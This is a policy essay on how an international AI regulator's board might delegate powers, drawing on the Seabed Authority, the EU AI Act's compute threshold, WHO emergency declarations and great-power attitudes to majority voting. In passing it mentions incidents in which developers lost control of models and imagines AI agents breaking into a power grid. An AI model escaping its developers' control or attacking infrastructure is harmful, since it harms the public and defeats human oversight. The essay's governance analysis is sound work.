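| Eight votes to revoke | 8, by voting no or abstaining | Continues |
| Ten votes to revoke | 6, by voting no or abstaining | Continues |
| Fifteen votes to revoke | 1, by voting no or abstaining | Continues |
| Eight votes to renew | 8, by voting yes | Ends |

So the same opinions on the board produce opposite results, and the three members who abstain decide the matter without intending to. A renewal rule should count all 15 members, as this one does. Otherwise six supporters could renew the delegation at a poorly attended meeting. But a power may then lapse because governments are distracted.

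The treaty should also prevent a small majority from using delegation to make decisions that require a larger one. Suppose changing the threshold takes ten votes but creating a committee takes only eight. Eight members who could not lower the threshold themselves could appoint a committee of seven engineers who would. This differs from the situation in the 1954 opinion, in which the Court let the tribunal's awards stand although the budget needed two-thirds of the Assembly. The Court reasoned that the UN already owed the money and that the Assembly had not delegated its own functions, whereas the eight members would be delegating the decision for which the treaty required ten votes. The treaty could prevent this by requiring at least as many votes to delegate a power as to use it, and no more votes to revoke a delegation than to grant it.

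### Did the outvoted states agree to this?

A state that voted against creating the committee could object that it had never agreed to obey a committee. It ratified a treaty with a 15-member board on which it had, or could hope for, a seat. On the board it could argue, trade favours and see the evidence, and it may have joined only because its vote carried extra weight there. It would lose all of this if the decisions moved to seven engineers with equal votes. The objection is close to the reasoning in *Meroni*, where the Court treated the choice of who decides as part of what the treaty guaranteed.

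The usual reply is that a state consents to a treaty's procedures as well as its rules. Sarooshi argues that an organisation's powers come originally from its members, each of which confers them when it ratifies the treaty. He rejects as too formalistic the argument that the powers come from the treaty instead. If the treaty lets a majority of the board both bind states and delegate the board's powers, each state accepted both clauses when it ratified. A committee with no more power than the board adds no new kind of duty, since the board itself could have outvoted the same state on the threshold.

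This reply is convincing when the treaty has a clear delegation clause and the board can take the power back. It is much weaker when the treaty has no delegation clause, because it relies on consent to something that nobody wrote down. The type of grant also matters. Sarooshi, in *International Organizations and Their Exercise of Sovereign Powers*, places the powers that states give to organisations on a scale from agency, through delegation, to full transfer. His subject is grants by states, but the distinction is also useful within an organisation. If six members can stop the other nine from taking a power back, the grant is close to a transfer, and a government that agreed to delegation has not obviously agreed to that.

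Britain raised a similar objection when it challenged ESMA's powers. It lost, but it had a court that could rule on the limits of those powers. In an AI regulator without a tribunal, the majority that created the committee would probably also decide whether it had been entitled to do so. An outvoted state could then only comply, refuse or leave.

A right of recall would let such states challenge a committee's decisions but not veto them. Any five board members could bring a committee decision before the full board within 14 days, and the decision would stand unless eight members voted to overturn it. If eight members had created the committee over the objections of seven, the seven could force a debate on every new threshold but would need one more vote to overturn it.

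## How does delegation work in existing regulators?

Under a right of recall, eight members of a 15-member board could overturn a committee's decision. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates seabed mining beyond national waters, makes its experts' advice much harder to reject. The European Commission can change the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act unless either of two political bodies objects. At the World Health Organization (WHO), one official can declare a global emergency without a vote by member states.

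### Mining plans that stand unless states reject them

The Seabed Authority has a Council of 36 states, which elects the 41 experts on its Legal and Technical Commission, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). A company that wants to explore or mine the seabed finds a state to sponsor it and submits a plan of work. The experts review the plan and can recommend approval by a simple majority of those voting.

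Under a 1994 agreement that revised the mining rules in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the Council must approve a recommended plan unless two-thirds of the members present and voting oppose it, including a majority in each of four groups. Three of the groups have four seats each and represent large consumers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining, and large exporters of the minerals. The fourth group consists of the developing states in the Council's other seats. If the Council makes no decision, normally within 60 days, the plan goes ahead.

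If all 36 members vote, this form of reverse voting requires 24 votes to reject a plan, including at least three from each group of four. Two members of one such group can therefore save a plan that the other 34 members oppose. Suppose each member independently has an 80% chance of opposing a plan. At least two-thirds of the Council would vote against it about 98% of the time, but requiring three votes from each group of four would lower the chance of rejection to about 55%.

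The recommendation also determines which side needs a two-thirds majority. When 20 members oppose a plan and 16 support it, the plan stands if the experts recommended it, because its opponents are four votes short of two-thirds. If the experts advised against it or made no recommendation, the plan fails, because its supporters would need two-thirds.

Industrialised countries wanted this rule because they feared that states without mining companies would use their majority to turn away the industrialised countries' companies. A company is more likely to pay for years of exploration if it knows that a technically sound plan probably won't be rejected for political reasons. The United States pushed hard for the 1994 changes but never joined.

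The rule is riskier when the Council hasn't yet agreed on the standards a plan must meet. In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Council two years to finish its regulations for commercial mining. After that, the Council would have to consider an application even if the regulations weren't finished. Shortly before the deadline, Pew Charitable Trusts (2023), an American policy organisation, warned that reverse voting could force the Council to approve mining that the vast majority of its members opposed. It described proposals for the Council to have the experts report on such a plan without recommending approval or rejection.

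That instruction would bring back the ordinary rule, and the plan would need two-thirds in favour. But the experts would be withholding their judgement to change the majority required, and a company could argue that the Convention entitles it to a recommendation. The Council has not had to settle the point. In July 2026 delegates were still discussing which standards to finish before the first application for commercial mining.

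### The seabed experts and their critics

Environmental groups have complained for years that the Legal and Technical Commission meets mostly in private, has too few marine ecologists, and includes people who work for governments or institutes that hold mining contracts. This secrecy is a more serious problem under reverse voting, because a large majority of states may have to accept advice whose reasoning they can't fully examine.

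Defenders reply that data on mineral deposits are commercially valuable and that the Convention requires the experts to protect them. The Commission's chair also reports to the Council and answers questions. The Council enlarged the Commission from 30 experts to 41 for the term that began in 2023, making room for more ecologists. In July 2026 the Council welcomed the Commission's naming of contractors whose performance needs attention, and asked the secretary-general to keep naming them in the annual report.

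Adding seats to the Commission has not solved its members' shortage of time. Its meeting that began in February 2026 had 33 experts, significantly more than the previous one (International Seabed Authority, 2026), yet the Commission again asked governments to give their nominees enough time and resources for the work. If all 33 voted, 17 could recommend a plan that even a majority of the Council would then struggle to stop.

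The Commission's workload has also grown beyond reviewing plans. It does the work of an Economic Planning Commission that formally exists but does not operate, according to PINA, a Pacific news association. It is also drafting technical standards, because the Council has left much of the detail of its mining regulations to them. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–19 March 2026* (2026) notes that the draft regulations refer to many standards, but only a few exist so far.

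In July 2026 the Council had to decide whether to extend the exploration contract of Nauru Ocean Resources. The firm's parent, The Metals Company, was trying to mine under American law, outside the Authority. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) explains that this attempt largely prompted the Commission's inquiry into whether contractors, including Nauru Ocean Resources and its sister firm Tonga Offshore Mining, were breaking their contracts. Greenpeace urged the Council to use the extension to respond. The Council followed the experts' recommendation and extended the contract, along with a German and a Chinese one. Several governments stressed that the extension would not prejudice the inquiry.

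The Council may have been acting fairly, and an AI board should also avoid punishing a developer before it has established a violation. But the Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), and the Council seems never to have rejected a plan that its experts recommended. Either all the plans were good or the power to reject them is too hard to use.

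The two sister companies have challenged the inquiry before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the court for such cases, which has ordered provisional measures. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026), no court had examined the legal limits of the Authority's discretion before. The Council has told the experts to give the contractors under inquiry the relevant information by the end of its next annual session. This suggests that the mining companies, like the environmental groups, had trouble finding out what the experts were doing.

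A regular review could correct such problems. The Convention requires a review of the whole seabed regime every five years, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–25 July 2025* (2025) reports that the parties had finished only one in 30 years, in 2017.

### A compute threshold that the EU can change without a new law

The EU's AI Act is the closest working example of delegation in AI regulation. Under *Article 51*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer then has extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The article requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware.

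The European Commission can change less essential parts of an EU law through a delegated act, without a new vote on the law itself. *Article 97* on the Commission's website sets out the procedure as it stood on 27 July 2026. The Commission consults experts from each member state, adopts the act and immediately notifies the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of national ministers. Each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objected, an act adopted on 1 March 2027 would take effect in early June, or in early September if the period were extended. It could take effect sooner if both bodies said they would not object.

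Either Parliament or the Council, where national governments vote, can stop the act by objecting. Under the EU's founding treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament, currently 361 of 720, or a qualified majority of governments. Absences therefore help the Commission. But opponents need to win in only one body, whereas opponents of a seabed mining plan must win in every group.

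Parliament or the Council of the EU can also revoke the power at any time. Revocation doesn't affect acts already in force, so a Parliament that missed the deadline for objecting to a new threshold could not remove it by revoking the power. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either body opposes renewal at least three months before it ends.

The Commission does not seem to have used this power to change the threshold so far, though it has considered doing so since at least July 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that month that the Commission would brief governments on its plans in September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note, listed a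 threshold review among the year's priorities. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update. Uuk's survey of the Act's enforcement in late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), mentions no change.

If what a run of a given size can achieve triples every year, as MIRI's drafters assume, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP could achieve about 4.3 times as much at the end of those 16 months as at the start. A three-month objection period accounts for a factor of only about 1.3. Most of the delay came before the formal procedure began.

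Part of the difficulty is that there are reasonable arguments for both raising and lowering the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time. But better methods make smaller training runs more dangerous. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would also have excluded most of the Claude models released in 2026 from the presumption.

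### The panel that can raise an alarm

Under the AI Act, the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets the panel issue an alert only if a majority of its members (31 experts) agree. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models, has two weeks to respond. It can start seeking information from the developer, evaluating the model or demanding changes, or it can close the alert. It can also ask for more detail before it decides. A third of the panel (20 experts) can authorise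 a request to a developer for information, but the Office may refuse to send it.

Experts on the panel may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the panel's secretariat publishes their declarations of interest. They are less independent of the Commission, which selects them, appoints their chair on their recommendation and assigns their paid work. The AI Office also helps to run their secretariat. However, the experts can prepare an alert on their own initiative, so the Commission can't stop them from raising a danger it would prefer to ignore.

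The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The European Commission convened a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The panel then contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes this work and the panel's meeting on 23 November but mentions no alert.

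So far, the panel seems to have influenced enforcement by helping the AI Office, without issuing an alert that would force the Office to respond. That may be enough while the two agree. An alert would matter more if the Office were reluctant to act against a developer, and nobody yet knows whether 31 experts would vote for one in that case.

### One official who can declare an emergency

Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, the WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a global emergency, without a vote by the Executive Board. The WHO first assesses the outbreak and consults the government concerned. The Director-General then convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts and hears its advice before deciding.

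A declaration of a "public health emergency of international concern" allows the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) to issue temporary recommendations on matters such as screening, vaccination and travel. These recommendations are not binding on states and expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them.

This procedure can take days but has often taken much longer. The WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in West Africa in March 2014 and did not declare an emergency until August. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press showed officials worrying in June that a declaration would anger the affected countries and damage their economies. During a later Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the committee advised against a declaration three times before supporting one in July 2019. In January 2020 the committee split over whether to recommend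 a declaration for the new coronavirus, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited another week before declaring an emergency.

In July 2022, when mpox was spreading in dozens of countries, WHO Director-General Tedros declared an emergency even though nine of the committee's members opposed a declaration and only six supported one. If the regulations had required the committee's consent, those nine members could have prevented the declaration. The regulations instead make one named person responsible for the decision, and that person can't blame the committee if it is a bad one.

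The WHO also kept the names of most committee members secret during the 2009 influenza pandemic, to protect them from outside pressure. Critics suspected that drug companies had influenced the committee. An independent review found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy, and the WHO now publishes the names.

Amendments to the regulations took effect for most countries in September 2025. They add a higher level of alarm, a "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The Director-General already had to send governments the committee's views, and must now also send them its composition and the evidence behind temporary recommendations. The Director-General still decides whether to declare an emergency, and the recommendations remain non-binding. The United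 States rejected the amendments in July 2025, partly on grounds of sovereignty.

The WHO's experience therefore gives only limited support to the thirty-day clause in MIRI's drafts, which would let a director-general change binding limits. Governments have let the WHO's director-general declare an emergency, but they kept the power to decide how to respond. If a declaration could close borders or stop a training run, officials would come under far more pressure not to make one.

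### Why organs drift from their mandates

Political scientists call a body that grants authority a principal and the body that receives it an agent. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), edited by Darren Hawkins, David Lake, Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney, divides an agent's failures into shirking (working less than its principals want) and slippage (moving policy towards its own preferences). Principals can write detailed rules, demand reports, choose agents who share their aims, make agents check one another, or punish them.

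Each of these controls has a drawback. A detailed rule removes some of the flexibility that made delegation attractive. A group of states finds it hard to punish an agent because its members must first agree, and the agent can exploit their divisions. Reverse voting makes those divisions much easier to exploit. In the Seabed Authority, an agent can prevail with the support of two states in the right group of the Council, even if every other member objects.

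The 2006 book tested these ideas mainly through case studies of organisations such as the WHO, the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization. The studies show how agents gain room to act on their own, but they cannot show how often agents misuse it.

In *Beyond Institutional Design*, Ranjit Lall (2017) argues that member states are usually the bigger problem. A government may use an organisation to help its own companies or allies, even when this harms the purpose all members agreed on. Lall compared the performance of about 50 international organisations, using evaluations by donor governments and a survey of the organisations' staff. He found that organisations with more control over their own policies in practice performed better. Formal rules were a poor predictor of this control. Partnerships with outside groups and technically complex work were better predictors,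 because they made it harder for governments to interfere.

The finding is useful but not conclusive. Lall compared organisations at a single point in time, so governments may have given more freedom to those that already performed well. Many of the organisations he studied distribute aid or advice, and a donor government may apply different standards to a food agency than to a body that could shut down its data centres. Lall's detailed comparison of three food agencies makes his explanation more credible, but their work is also very different from regulating AI.

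Both problems appear in the three cases. When experts from Namibia and South Korea left the seabed commission in 2026, each country nominated its own expert's replacement, and the Council elected both nominees. France and Germany pressed the European Commission for a threshold that would suit local companies. The WHO officials who hesitated over Ebola in 2014 had reason to fear the reaction of governments whose cooperation they needed. These events fit Lall's account better than the idea that officials seized power, though they don't prove that anyone acted improperly.

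Technically complex work might protect an AI regulator's staff from governments, as Lall suggests, but it would also make the staff rely more on developers to explain their own models.

### What an AI regulator could copy

| | Seabed mining plans | EU compute threshold | WHO emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Normally 60 days for the Council to decide, after the experts' review | Three to six months after adoption, but no change in over a year of discussion | Days at best; sometimes months |
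| Expertise | 41 experts who depend on governments for time and resources | Commission staff, national experts and advice from a 60-member panel | A new committee for each emergency |
| Transparency | Mostly closed meetings, with public reports | Public acts; panel members' interests and most opinions published | Closed meetings, with members' names and views published |
| Ease of reversal | Two-thirds of Council votes, with a majority in each group | Either political body can block it; after that, a new act or law | The Director-General can end it; recommendations lapse after three months |

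Reverse voting is the fastest of these methods when a board is divided, but an AI treaty should use it for restrictions, not permissions. A pause ordered by the experts could stand unless two-thirds of the board voted to lift it, while a licence would need the board to vote for it. A mistaken pause would usually delay a developer and cost it some money, but reverse voting on licences could let the experts approve a dangerous training run that nearly every government opposed.

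The Seabed Authority's separate majorities would be a bad addition to such a rule. If four leading AI powers formed one group, any two of them could keep a third country's project paused even if the rest of the board wanted to lift the pause. A single two-thirds vote of the members, excluding the state that owned the project and the state that complained, would be harder to abuse.

The EU's procedure for the threshold needs a deadline for action. An AI treaty could require its technical committee to publish a new figure every three months, even if it proposed no change. The figure could take effect after 14 days unless eight of 15 board members objected. If the old limit weakened threefold a year, it would weaken by about 4% during those 14 days, compared with about 32% during the EU's three months. Governments would have little time to study the figure, but they could reject it and ask for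 another.

A panel with the power to demand an answer would be worth copying almost unchanged. It takes few resources and gives experts recourse when a regulator is reluctant to act. The EU rules require the AI Office to explain a refusal to request information, but do not require it to explain closing an alert. An AI treaty should require that explanation too, with a confidential version for the board if the reasons would reveal a security flaw.

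A regulator could adopt the WHO's idea that one official may act against the majority of the advisers, provided that their advice becomes public and the measure expires automatically. The delays over Ebola suggest also requiring the director-general to accept or refuse an emergency measure in writing within 48 hours if a third of the advisers ask for one.

The seabed experts' attendance problem may be the easiest to avoid. An AI regulator could employ a smaller committee full-time, pay its members from the common budget and give each a single long term, so that none of them needed a government's support to attend or to keep the job. The regulator would still have to compete for experts with AI companies, which can pay far more.

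## Would the leading AI states accept a board that can outvote them?

Companies in the United States and China train most of the strongest AI models, so an AI regulator would have little to regulate without those two countries. Neither country has offered to join a board that could overrule it. Some supporters of international oversight would still press for an agency with real powers. Others would settle for a body that only sets standards, or would have governments check on one another without a board.

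### An agency, a standards body or no board

On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They came from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, and from the European Commission. They urged UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the IAEA (Anews, 2026).

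The comparison with the IAEA implies stronger powers than the leaders' text proposes. The IAEA's Board can find a state in breach by majority vote, but the leaders proposed no board, voting rule or binding decisions. An institution that could only convene states would depend on them to reach agreement. The vague wording probably made the call easier to sign.

The best argument for a stronger agency is the poor record of voluntary rules. UN experts first met in 2004 to discuss how states should behave in cyberspace, and they set out 11 norms in 2015. *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion article in the Indian Express, points out that the norms are still voluntary and that attacks on critical infrastructure continue. It proposes making a few duties on AI binding from the start: independent tests above a compute threshold, prompt reports of serious incidents, advance notice of large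 training runs, and proof that a developer can withdraw a dangerous model. A government could accept all of these without letting a board stop its companies from training models, so they might be a realistic first mandate.

Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argue that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) from 2010 to 2018. The OPCW is evidence for their case, because the United States, Russia and China all belong to it and none has a veto.

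Fairness is another argument for an agency in which African countries have votes. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) points out that most of these countries use models built by foreign companies, but may suffer more than their share of the fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs that AI causes. Votes would give them some say over binding rules.

Trager (2026), who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, thinks a binding treaty between the United States and China is out of reach for now. In *Foreign Affairs* he proposes a body that would set safety standards for governments to write into their own laws. It would certify countries that complied and name those that didn't, but no foreign inspector would enter a company. His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which rates countries' laws against money laundering. The G7 created the FATF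 in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, so no parliament had to ratify a treaty.

FATF puts countries with weak laws on a grey list or a black list. Banks often stop doing business in blacklisted countries because they can be fined billions for mishandling a risky client. In Trager's version, members would refuse to trade chips, cloud computing and AI products with badly regulated countries. The Netherlands could withhold its lithography machines, South Korea its memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan their chipmaking materials. He thinks governments could set this up within months, and that the United States and China would probably join if their trading partners did.

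FATF's history supports his claim about speed better than his claim about great powers. It adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. It also put Russia on its first blacklist in 2000, and Russia tightened its laws and joined FATF three years later. But FATF decides by consensus. It has grey-listed several of its own members, including Türkiye and South Africa, but it seems never to have listed the United States or China. An AI body that listed the United States would be asking Dutch and South Korean companies to give up American customers. The United States could also retaliate, as it threatened to do over shipping emissions.

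Pressure on companies might work better than pressure on governments. LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, suggest that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, open their combined markets only to developers that accept safety tests and independent audits. An American company could comply without waiting for its government. LaForge and Orr also report that more than 30 leaders had endorsed the September call by the end of October, although signing is much easier than shutting out a popular product.

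*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence to 2040. The group thinks it would otherwise arrive in 2030. The plan has no global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, and the others verify that it does. The plan's main attraction is that neither government would have to obey a majority of other states. Its weakness is that nobody could rule on a dispute. If China concluded that an American lab had broken a limit and Washington denied it, China could only complain, retaliate or quit.

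Critics on the forum LessWrong have focused on learning algorithms that can run on modest hardware. One argues that controls on large data centres won't be enough if researchers publish such an algorithm. The critic would restrict the publication of AI research and station Chinese officials permanently in American labs, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another commenter replies that both governments would then know the algorithm, and either could run it in secret. Others answer that the plan already tries to slow research on algorithms, and one would prefer to restrict the supply of chips, which might provide an extra 15 to 30 years. A board would face the same danger, since its inspectors would be no better than a rival government at finding a small secret run.

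### What the United States and China have said and done

The United States, China and India did not sign the September call. On 22 September, the day after the call's launch, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that Britain and France were also missing from the first list of signatories. Their absence probably means less, because in November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, won the support of governments and seven AI companies for a softer appeal for independent assessments and incident reports, and the British prime minister took part. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports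 that the French announcement mentioned no sanctions.

Trump's main reason seems to be that he thinks America is winning. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and put its lead over China at a year or more. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This reasoning depends on the lead, so a government that saw its rival catching up might find a shared limit more attractive, although the rival would then have less reason to agree to one.

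During the same visit, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), refers to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid and Washington had to convince Beijing that it wasn't an attack. But an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks what counts as an incident and who will answer the call.

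The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, when Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", which could cover anything from a shared test for bioweapons to a promise to keep talking. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

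None of these arrangements involves a vote, so each government can block anything it dislikes. MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, think this is the right way to begin. They want experts to exchange testing methods without binding commitments, and they would keep export controls out of the talks. Such exchanges might later grow into a wider network and would give a future board better evidence, but they wouldn't bring either country closer to accepting its votes.

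China's public position is friendlier to international rules. In July Xi said that no single country should dominate AI, and at the White House in September he called for development "always under human control", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). China also proposed WAICO, hosts it and was the first to ratify its founding agreement. A two-thirds majority of WAICO's voting members can outvote China, so China has already accepted majority rule in an AI organisation, although that organisation has no evident power to restrict anyone's AI.

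The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American research group, sees WAICO as a structure in which Beijing sets the rules. China has one vote, like every other member, so the voting rules don't guarantee that. Its influence would have to come from hosting the organisation, helping to write the early procedures and offering technology to poorer members.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis. It considers enforceable agreements untenable for the United States and China at present, because the United States can regulate its companies at home if it wants to, and China can't let outsiders examine confidential model weights and training processes. China's objection may be easier to meet, since inspectors could count chips and measure how much computation a training run used without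 copying the model, much as chemical weapons inspectors accept limits on what they see at a sensitive site.

A crisis has led the United States to accept a board that could outvote it before. In 1974, after an Arab oil embargo, the United States and its allies founded the International Energy Agency. Their treaty provides for members to share oil when supplies fall by 7%, and the sharing starts automatically unless a special majority votes to stop it. The United States could therefore be left with a costly duty it had voted against. However, the other members were its allies, and an AI board would need to include China.

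### Do great powers ever accept majority rule?

The UN Security Council is the strongest evidence that powerful states don't accept boards that can outvote them. When smaller countries opposed the veto at the UN's founding conference in 1945, the American delegate Tom Connally told them they could defeat it, but then there would be no UN Charter, and he tore up a copy of the draft. The Council can impose sanctions and authorise war, and none of its permanent members would join without a way to block such decisions.

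Great powers have accepted defeat in other international bodies, including by majority vote and where large industries were at stake. In 1971 the UN General Assembly voted 76 to 35 to give China's seat to the government in Beijing, over American opposition. In 2007 it passed the UN budget by 142 votes to one, with the United States voting against. The United States dropped tariffs on steel in 2003 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and China abolished its export quotas on rare earths in 2015 after losing another.

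They have usually had some protection in these organisations.

| Organisation | How it can overrule the United States or China | What protects them |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Two-thirds of members voting can set the budget | Most of its other decisions are recommendations |
| WTO | Until 2019, a final ruling stood unless every member agreed to reject it | Limited to trade, with an exception for security; six months' notice to leave |
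| IAEA | A majority of Board members voting | Both countries choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors |
| OPCW | Two-thirds of the council, or of those voting in the plenary | Limited to chemical weapons; 90 days' notice to leave |
| ICAO | Two-thirds of the Council | Any state can keep its own rule by filing a difference |
| Montreal Protocol | Two-thirds of parties voting, with a majority in each of two groups | Limited to listed chemicals; one year's notice to leave |

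Some states have added protection that the treaty doesn't offer. A 1998 US law on the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the Convention gives no such right. To stop losing cases at the WTO, the United States also blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, which required every member's consent, until the appeals body stopped working in December 2019. A drafter who gives a board strong majority powers should therefore check whether a single member could block any other step, such as approving a budget or making an appointment.

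These protections would be harder to copy in an AI treaty. An opt-out for the United States and China would leave the largest training runs outside the limits. A narrow mandate would help less than it does for chemical weapons, because most armies had stopped wanting those, whereas both governments see AI as a source of wealth and military strength. Exit is also a problem, because a training run can take less time than most notice periods.

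But supporters of a veto tend to forget that the rival gets one too. A country that expects to win most votes may do better without vetoes. In 1950, when most UN members usually sided with the United States, it backed a resolution that let the General Assembly recommend collective action when a veto stopped the Security Council from acting. The United States did not cast its first veto until 1970. By then, dozens of newly independent states had joined the UN, and the United States could no longer count on a majority. An American government with many allies on an AI board might also prefer a board without vetoes. China would then have good reason to reject such a board, unless it thought its partners in WAICO would vote with it.

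A compromise could limit how much either country might lose from one vote. Suppose nine members of a 15-member board could pause all large training runs in every member country for up to 60 days, but any longer pause needed the consent of both the United States and China. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, efficiency rises by about 20% in 60 days. Both countries would stop together, so the pause should have little effect on the lead that Trump wants to keep. The treaty would have to prevent the nine from ordering a new pause every 60 days. It would also need inspections good enough for Washington to confirm that Beijing was honouring the pause. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* raises the question of whether Washington would accept a freeze without such confirmation.

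### The fear of a board that is too strong

Some critics worry more that somebody will control a strong board than that the great powers will reject it. A board that can approve or stop the training of advanced AI might decide which countries and companies grow rich from it. A majority could hold back a rival and call this a safety measure. If only the board's members had access to the most capable models, outside governments might be too weak to resist them.

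AI companies are one possible source of capture. Some political and technology leaders suspect that AI firms want rules that entrench their dominance or put their own executives in charge, Mail & Guardian reports. Three of those executives have designed much of what the United States is considering, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed mandatory outside testing with legal power to block releases, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body. Both ideas may be good, but a regulator that relied on companies for both money and information would find it hard to act against them.

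Powerful governments are at least as likely to capture a board as to be outvoted by one. In April 2002, at the urging of the United States, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 48 to seven, with 43 abstentions, to remove its first Director-General, José Bustani. The United States accused him of mismanagement. Bustani believed it wanted him gone because he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention shortly before the American invasion. Majority voting didn't protect the agency from its most powerful member, which won the votes it needed.

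Under Trager's design, nobody would control training, but a body that only grades countries can come under pressure too. In 2021 an outside investigation found that World Bank managers had pressed staff to improve China's place in a ranking of business rules while the bank was seeking more capital from its members. China moved from 85th to 78th. One of the managers denied wrongdoing, and the bank abandoned the ranking. A country could lose its chip supply over a poor AI safety grade, so governments would try much harder to influence the grade.

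One response is to leave the power with national governments. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wants every country to license AI companies immediately, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm and shut out firms that can't meet basic safety requirements. Nobody could capture all these regulators at once. But a government with no leading AI company can only refuse entry to a dangerous model, and the model's agents could still attack its networks from abroad.

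The concern about concentrated power also applies today, when a few companies and two governments already make most of the important decisions. A board would be worse only if it gave them more control than they have now or made that control harder to challenge. MIRI's two-member council might do both. A board with elected members and narrow powers would carry less of this risk, provided outsiders could check what it did.

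### Courts, disclosure, rotation and withdrawal

A court can force a powerful board to hear the people it affects. In 2001 a Security Council committee put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and governments froze his assets without giving him a hearing. The EU's highest court annulled the European freeze in 2008 because he had not been heard. The Security Council created an ombudsperson the next year to review such listings, and took Kadi off the list in 2012. An AI treaty could give developers and states a tribunal from the start that could cancel any order the board had not justified. A disputed limit on training should normally stay in force during the case, since a tribunal can compensate a company for a delay but can't reverse the release of a model.

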